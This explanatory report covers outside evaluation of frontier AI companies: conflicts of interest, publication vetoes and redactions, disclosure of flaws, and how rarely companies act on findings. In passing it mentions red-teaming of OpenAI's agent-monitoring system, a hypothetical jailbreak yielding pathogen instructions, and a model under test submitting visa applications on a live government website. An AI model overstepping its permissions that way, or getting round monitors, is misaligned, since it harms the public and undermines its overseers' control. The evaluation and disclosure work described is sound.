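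METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about how the need for good relations with AI companies affected its work. In this pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. To maintain good relations, METR let any company withdraw without publicity, set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and most of these concessions seem small. Letting companies withdraw without publicity is more serious, because a company that disliked METR's findings had the most reason to leave, and readers would never have known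 that it had taken part.

Accenture has a much larger stake in the company it evaluates. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion in evaluation, and they are also investing jointly in a "Claude Center of Excellence" to design products for business customers.

Universities take company money too, usually as grants and credits. In 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, computing and credits to a consortium of 15 research institutions. Credits from one company can unintentionally bias a comparison between models, because a research group can afford more attempts and better tuning for that company's models. To avoid this, the group can fix the number of runs per model in advance and find other funding for the models without credits.

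Conflicts of interest can also be personal. A student who hopes to work at Anthropic has one that will not appear in any grant agreement. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. A university group could extend this rule to cover consulting work and job applications.

Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start. An evaluator could then offend one company without losing its income. But the Forum is the companies' industry body, so the fund would need managers whom the companies don't appoint.

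### Social ties and effective altruism

Social ties between evaluators and AI companies are harder to regulate than payments. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no for three reasons: METR isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

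Many of these ties involve effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to choose the donations and careers that do the most good, and that has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers. Critics object that one small community funds evaluators, works for them, and staffs the AI companies' safety teams. METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both grew out of the movement. METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The ban on donations that METR describes mentions the companies' employees but not their investors.

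METR discloses the conflicts of interest it can't remove and publishes criticism anyway. In May 2026, for example, it wrote that a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. An evaluator trying to please its friends would be unlikely to publish that. But METR still agreed that the risk was low, so its relationship with Anthropic has not yet been tested by a finding that one of the company's models is too dangerous.

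A practical defence is also that few people can do this work, and many of them learned how because they were afraid of AI. Their outlook may make them more alarmed than the public, which would do little to help the companies. It could still distort their choice of what to test, since people who worry mainly about losing control of AI may neglect biased or bad medical advice. University groups from other fields can correct that without special access.

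### What OpenAI's contract takes away

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The excerpts show what a researcher is likely to give up, though they are illustrative and individual contracts may differ.

The first excerpt covers publication. The evaluator may use its own work for research, teaching and academic papers on three conditions:

- The use is not commercial.
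- It reveals no confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand.
- OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing before any publication or disclosure.

For some evaluators, OpenAI "licenses back" this right, which implies that OpenAI owns the work. The third condition is the most important because, as worded, it lets OpenAI veto publication. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit it to those grounds. The excerpt also doesn't set a deadline for an answer or let the evaluator tell readers about a refusal.

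The same excerpt defines confidential information to include any model, including "versions and snapshots", that is still unreleased on the planned publication date, all its outputs, and any work the evaluator created with it. Evaluators who test before release often get an early checkpoint, and OpenAI may then launch a later one, so their results could remain confidential even after a model of the same name is released.

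The second excerpt is broader. It makes confidential the evaluator's own work, the terms of the agreement, and whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business or technology. An evaluator bound by it can't tell readers what it agreed to, which they need to know to judge its independence. The evaluator may use the information only for the job OpenAI hired it to do, so a group could have trouble applying what it learned to its next study. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it received legitimately from someone else.

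The third excerpt is less restrictive, and its different vocabulary suggests that it comes from a different agreement. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, though two years is a long wait in this field. Noncommercial research on a publicly released version isn't confidential, which is the exemption a university needs most.

If a contract let OpenAI veto publication, a university's lawyers would probably object to that clause first. Many universities let a sponsor delay a paper to check for confidential information but not block it, partly because students have to publish their theses. In the United States, a project subject to a veto can also lose the exemption from export controls that covers openly publishable research. A group could offer OpenAI 30 days to review a paper, after which the group may publish if OpenAI hasn't replied. The group should also ask for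 a short list of the kinds of information OpenAI may remove, and for the right to say that something was removed. If OpenAI refuses, the group can still test the public model without signing such an agreement.

OpenAI seems to have used its veto lightly on METR's GPT-5 report. METR's Lucas Sato listed what the report left out: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said the redactions changed neither the conclusions nor the tone, and that the review was reasonable for a report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. But a veto matters most when findings are worrying, and METR's were reassuring.

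### How METR's terms improved

METR has since obtained better terms for some of its work.

| Arrangement | Who approves the report | What the company may remove | What readers learn about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published excerpts, 2025 | OpenAI | Anything, by withholding approval | Not covered |
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | METR | Any non-public information about itself | METR mentions removals it considers highly relevant to its conclusions |
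| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | METR | Any non-public information | METR may say that Anthropic removed something and whether its findings depend on it |

In the pilot, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. But METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

Anthropic has narrower redaction rights under the embedded access it announced in October than it had for the November assessment, which METR had begun in August. Anthropic can now require redactions only within agreed categories of sensitive information, as EconoTimes reported. However, Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories, so a broad one such as "commercially sensitive" could let it remove almost as much as before.

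### Reading a report with most of the evidence removed

METR's November assessment shows what readers can learn when a company uses these rights heavily. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic supplied internal data and let METR interview employees over about 11 weeks. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them.

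Despite the redactions, readers get the conclusion and an idea of how uncertain it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace.

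METR also provided a partial check by publishing an analysis based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

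A sceptic who ignores all the hidden evidence therefore reaches a central estimate close to METR's, but can't rule out that Anthropic has barely sped up. To be more confident, the sceptic has to trust METR.

Readers have to trust METR even more on the cause. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, and called this a subjective judgement. Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on the share. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR was right to treat the polls as very weak evidence, because someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

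METR may have made the best use of its access by comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher true figure as plausible, which readers could not have learned from the public version alone. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

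Brinsa also relays a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. McCandlish repeated Anthropic's argument that the details could help other companies go faster, and added that they were commercially sensitive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, in what Chan and Huamani thought could be the largest offering ever. That gave it another reason to care which details became public, though there's no evidence that this affected the redactions.

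Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that trusting a good evaluator isn't enough. Accountants can audit a company in private because their profession has settled methods. AI evaluators have no such methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence and debate what it means. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, six weeks before the redacted assessment came out.

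A university group with similar restrictions can copy METR's table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table would be more useful if it also showed which conclusion each undisclosed item supports, and whether that conclusion would be stronger or weaker without the item. Regulators or journalists could then ask the company for specific items.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

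On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on embedded evaluation. The signatories include the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, whose employers would benefit from such conditions. All signed in a personal capacity. The table compares the letter's five conditions with METR's work at Anthropic.

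| Condition | What the letter asks for | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Editorial control; disclosure of conflicts; no ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them and no payment that depends on findings | Largely met, apart from free tokens and social ties |
| Different viewpoints | Several evaluators with different expertise, free to report disagreements | Partly met: Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture |
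| Transparency | Openness about methods, findings, access and terms; narrow non-disclosure agreements; contact with the board; limited redactions | Doubtful, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| Protection from retaliation | Protection against lawsuits, and funding that survives unflattering findings | Funding is safe, but access depends on Anthropic |
| Access | The same as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments | Largely met since October |

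Accenture doesn't meet the first condition, because its commercial partnership with Anthropic is clearly significant business.

The third condition allows redactions to protect "critical interests in intellectual property", among other things, but doesn't specify who decides what is critical. Anthropic could therefore argue that its November redactions complied. The letter also calls for a time limit on the redaction process, but METR published one week after its access for the assessment ended, so delay wasn't the problem here. A better rule would let someone other than the company settle disputes over what to remove.

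Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement in retaliation. METR's donors protect its income, but they can't make a company keep giving it access. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, although METR got more than it had expected, according to Brinsa. Only a legal right of access would fully solve this problem. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

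The AI Evaluator Forum wants conditions like these to become standard and enforceable. It cites AEF-1, a standard that sets terms for evaluations, as an example, and lists three evaluators, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, as early adopters. An evaluator can commit on its own to disclose conflicts of interest and refuse certain payments, but it needs the company's agreement on access, redactions and lawsuits. The standard will matter much more if companies have to accept it too.

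The letter asks companies to embed evaluators and also to give independent researchers more access. For most university groups, the request for access is more important than the five conditions, because these groups will never have an evaluator embedded at Anthropic.

### What a report should state

Readers can weigh an evaluator's dependence on a company only if the report describes it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting format that covers six subjects: who the evaluators are, what they examined, their methods, the access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports the researchers examined left out important context such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and type of access.

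A group can write most of a card in a few sentences. For the comparison of legal advice in Spanish and English, the group might state that four bilingual lawyers wrote the questions and graded the answers, that it used ordinary accounts, and that one company supplied $2,000 in credits. It would also state whether any company saw the paper before publication and, if so, what that company changed.

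STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, covers the results themselves. They wrote it for companies' reports on chemical and biological tests and included a three-page template, but most of it suits other subjects too. It asks for:

- the threat that the test is meant to represent
- how the evaluator built and scored the test
- how the evaluator elicited the model's best performance
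- the model's results, and those of a human baseline
- how the evaluator got from the results to a conclusion

The last item is easy to neglect, and OpenAI neglected it in its report on o3. A university group can avoid this by writing down before the first run what result would lead it to the opposite conclusion.

A report can also disclose too much. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out principles for evaluators of all kinds. As UK AISI summarises them, evaluators should clearly state a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on weapons or hacking and details of how to defeat safeguards. Publishing such material could help criminals and contaminate the test. A group that withholds it should describe what it left out, as it would for a company's redactions.

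### Reporting a dangerous flaw

Evaluators sometimes find flaws that others could exploit as soon as a report is published. Software security has long handled such flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes adapting this practice to AI, with standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports on all kinds of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a centre that passes reports on to everyone affected.

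Suppose a group finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. The group should stop collecting outputs once it has enough to show that the flaw is real, since any more would only add to the hazardous material it has to protect. It should save the exact prompt, the model version and the time, because the company may update the model the next day. The report to the company should explain how to reproduce the flaw, how often the prompt works, which company policies the answer violates and who could be harmed. It should also propose a publication date.

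Software security researchers commonly wait ninety days between reporting a flaw and publishing it, and this has worked for AI too. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT sometimes output its training data, including people's contact details, when asked to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November.

Reporting a flaw is harder with AI because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others, so telling one company isn't enough. The centre that Longpre and colleagues propose would pass the warning on to other developers. Without the centre, the group that found the flaw has to contact them itself. For flaws that involve weapons, a government institute may be a safer first contact than a long list of companies.

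Some flaws also have no fix. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so an attack on its safeguards may be as dangerous after 90 days as on the first day. In such cases, the group can publish that the flaw exists and how often the attack succeeded, and share the prompt only with people who need it to build defences.

A confidentiality agreement can prevent an evaluator from warning a government or another company about a flaw. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published let an evaluator disclose what a law or court requires, but they contain no exception for voluntary warnings. An evaluator should get that exception in writing before testing begins, because the company has a reason to refuse once the evaluator has found a flaw.

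## Whether companies and governments act on the findings

In most places, a company that gets a bad result from an outside evaluator has no legal duty to fix the problem, or even to reply. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined how often companies respond anyway. They found a documented fix for only about one in seven serious findings.

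### How the researchers counted responses

Casper and his colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers kept only adverse, evidence-based findings about an identifiable model or developer. A finding also had to describe a credible safety hazard by the standards of AI companies' own public safety frameworks. Only 211 findings, or 19%, met all these conditions.

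Of those, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" response by the company. They defined this as a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%).

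Using the companies' own frameworks makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as trivial. But the frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), and found it hard to tell from them whether a company had kept its commitments. Other researchers might therefore classify somewhat more or fewer findings as hazards. The frameworks also focus on catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. A finding that a model gives worse legal advice in Spanish than in English would probably not be among the 211, so the study shows little about how companies respond to much of the work that suits universities.

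The headline figures combine all types of evaluator, so they don't show whether universities get fewer responses than government institutes or nonprofits. Universities probably get fewer, because they are less likely than METR or the government institutes to have a contact at the company and a result before launch. A fair comparison would also have to account for the subject, since a company will probably act faster on a finding about biological weapons than on one about bad tax advice.

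The study also counts findings rather than reports. The 449 reports averaged about 2.5 findings each, so one report that a company ignored could account for several of the 154.

### Fixes that nobody announces

A company may fix a flaw without saying so, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. It may not want to alert attackers or admit that the flaw existed. The Belfer Center study would count either case as no response. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 flaws with no recorded response, they would have responded to 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The researchers therefore conclude only that there is little public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify. The count of 25 responses could also be too high, because an announced fix may not work.

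Findings that evaluators deliver privately make it harder to tell how often companies act on them. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets. Published findings will make companies look less responsive than they are if evaluators leave out problems that companies fixed after hearing about them privately, and more responsive than they are if companies suppress findings they don't intend to act on.

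System cards, a natural place to record responses to findings, say little about outside testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Brundage and colleagues add that system cards often omit details of outsiders' methods, and that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks.

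An evaluator has to retest a model to find out whether the company fixed a problem without announcing it. The evaluator runs the same test on the old and new versions, then adds new tasks of the same kind. If the new version passes only the original tasks, the company may have trained it on them without solving the underlying problem. The comparison requires continued access to the old version or a complete record of its answers.

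A retest alone can't show that the finding caused the fix. The best evidence for that would be the company's internal records, such as a dated entry linking the evaluator's report to a change in the software. A group without access to those records could run an experiment. Suppose it finds 40 minor, unrelated flaws, reports 20 of them chosen at random, and retests all 40 three months later. If 12 of the reported flaws and 5 of the others have been fixed, reporting seems to have raised the chance of a fix by 35 percentage points. With so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 to 64 points. The experiment is suitable only for minor flaws, because a group should not withhold a dangerous one.

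Regular testing could also reveal fixes that companies don't announce. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security, runs its own benchmarks on new models and publishes every result in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. It keeps the tasks private. A sudden improvement after someone reports a flaw would suggest a fix, but the cause might also be better training in general. Testing only at each release can also miss changes that a company makes between releases.

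### Findings that led to changes, and some that didn't

Some of the clearest responses followed evaluations that the company had arranged itself. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI changed its safeguards after outside testers attacked the model. Those changes would probably count as a mitigation in the Belfer study. The changes OpenAI made for the reviewers of its gpt-oss experiment might not, because they affected the experiment rather than the model.

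More recently, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The testers had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page private report on the weaknesses they found. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this.

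OpenAI was already changing the monitoring system during the exercise, so it might have fixed some of the weaknesses anyway. The public learned about the exercise on 22 October, ten weeks after it ended. Until then, anyone relying on public records would have missed both the weaknesses and any fixes.

The effect of outside ratings of whole companies is harder to trace. The nonprofit SaferAI rated companies' risk management in October 2024 and again later. Semafor reported that Meta scored half as much as Google DeepMind in the first round but overtook it in the second. Meta may have improved in response to the first rating or for other reasons. Google DeepMind objected that the second rating didn't take all of its safety work into account. Companies could make the same objection to any study that relies on public documents.

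Sometimes a follow-up finds no change. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published recommendations on the responsible deployment of generative AI and checked six developers' public policies six months later. *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* reports that none of the six, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had made the changes. The recommendations were policy proposals rather than fixes for measured flaws in a model, and a company could reasonably disagree with them. But if a company doesn't reply, outsiders can't tell whether it disagreed, was still working on the changes or never read the report.

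Repeated public criticism doesn't guarantee a reply. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and the institute recommended improvements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey.

### What governments have done

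The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one case involved binding action. One reason is that governments had few powers during most of the period. For example, the European Commission's enforcement powers, which let it demand documents, request corrective measures and run its own evaluations, began only in the last month the study covers.

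In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that these powers are not enough because companies still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public classification of such decisions, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. Outside evaluators could then compare a finding with what the company had said it considered safe.

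American officials have reacted faster to incidents than to evaluations. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the government's response after Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Within days, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. It then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

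An evaluator's finding that a model could cause harm isn't an incident, so these demands may not cover it. Incident reporting also has gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

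### Duties to respond in other industries

Casper and his colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies would respond more consistently if there were formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. American rules provide an example from each industry:

| Industry | Who finds the problem | What happens next |
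|---|---|---|
| Food | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | If a company refuses to recall dangerous food, the FDA can order it to |
| Drugs | FDA inspectors | The company has 15 business days to reply if it wants the FDA to consider its answer before deciding on a warning letter |
| Energy (nuclear) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors | The plant's operator usually has to explain a violation in writing, including how and when it will correct it |
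| Transport | National Transportation Safety Board | The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation to the department within 90 days, with a timetable or reasons for refusing |
| Finance | A listed company's auditor | If the auditor tells the board that managers have failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the board has one business day to inform the financial regulator, and if it doesn't, the auditor must |

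The transport example is the most useful for AI because the safety board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. The department can refuse, but it has to explain why. The board also tracks what happens to each recommendation, so it has the kind of record that the Belfer researchers had to reconstruct from public documents.

The finance example shows that a private evaluator's finding can trigger a legal duty, even when the evaluator is paid by the company it evaluates. Illinois has moved in this direction with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). But this requirement doesn't oblige a company to respond to a university that finds a flaw in its model.

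There are good objections to copying these systems. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, partly because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could check. Unlike a nuclear inspector, who can point to the rule a plant broke, an AI evaluator often has to argue about what the rule should be.

Outside findings can also be wrong, because faulty scoring programs and broken tasks are common even in popular benchmarks. A legal duty to fix every reported problem would make companies spend time on false alarms. It would also encourage them to train models to pass the particular test. Cotra points out that it is already hard to tell whether good results on alignment benchmarks come from this kind of training.

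A 90-day deadline, though reasonable for changing a railway rule, may also be too long for AI models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by June. A company could wait out the deadline and reply that it had replaced the model. A duty to respond might also make companies less willing to give evaluators access while access remains voluntary.

Brundage and colleagues also draw lessons from other industries but say they don't regard those industries as gold standards. They want AI auditing to have ways of correcting its own mistakes.

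Most of these objections apply more to a duty to fix a problem than to a duty to answer a finding. A company could answer by arguing that the finding is wrong or that the risk is acceptable, and the evaluator could then reply. Sensitive details could go to a regulator in private. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 90 days, and the answer would have to cover both the version of the model the evaluator tested and the current one.

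### Making a response more likely

Until such a duty exists, an academic group can make companies and governments more likely to act on its findings. It should start by working out who can fix the problem. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the underlying model, in the instructions that a software firm added or in the way the hospital uses it. A report addressed to "the AI industry" gives none of these organisations a reason to act. The group should name the company, product and version, and send the report to a specific person or team before publication.

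The report should also explain why the company ought to care. If the finding conflicts with a commitment in the company's safety framework, the group can quote the commitment. If the finding concerns a systemic risk in Europe, the group can also send it to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules.

A proposed fix is most useful if the group has tested it. Suppose the bilingual lawyers find that a model gives worse advice in Spanish because it asks fewer questions about the client's situation. They could add an instruction to ask for missing facts and rerun the test. They should also check that the instruction doesn't make the English answers worse or annoy clients with pointless questions. A company is more likely to adopt a change if it can see the benefits and the side effects.

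The group should plan the retest before it publishes, and tell the company when it will happen. At the Princeton project's average of $1.84 a run, retesting one model on 200 tasks costs $368. The group should also repeat the test after the next major release, because a later update can bring an old flaw back. University groups are well placed to do this, since they don't need an invitation to test a released model. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists outside researchers' ability to respond quickly to new problems as one advantage of independent evaluation.

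The results of the retest should go next to the original finding, with the date the group told the company, the company's reply and any change it claimed to have made. The group could attach this record to the card that *Audit Cards* proposes, and should distinguish four outcomes:

- The company announced a fix, and the retest confirmed it.
- The company announced a fix, but the flaw remained.
- The company announced nothing, but the flaw disappeared.
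- The company announced nothing, and the flaw remained.

The Belfer study could not distinguish between the last two outcomes using public documents. If many groups kept such records, a later study could estimate how often companies fix flaws silently. The records could also help regulators, because a dated report followed by a failed retest shows that the company knew about a flaw and had time to fix it.
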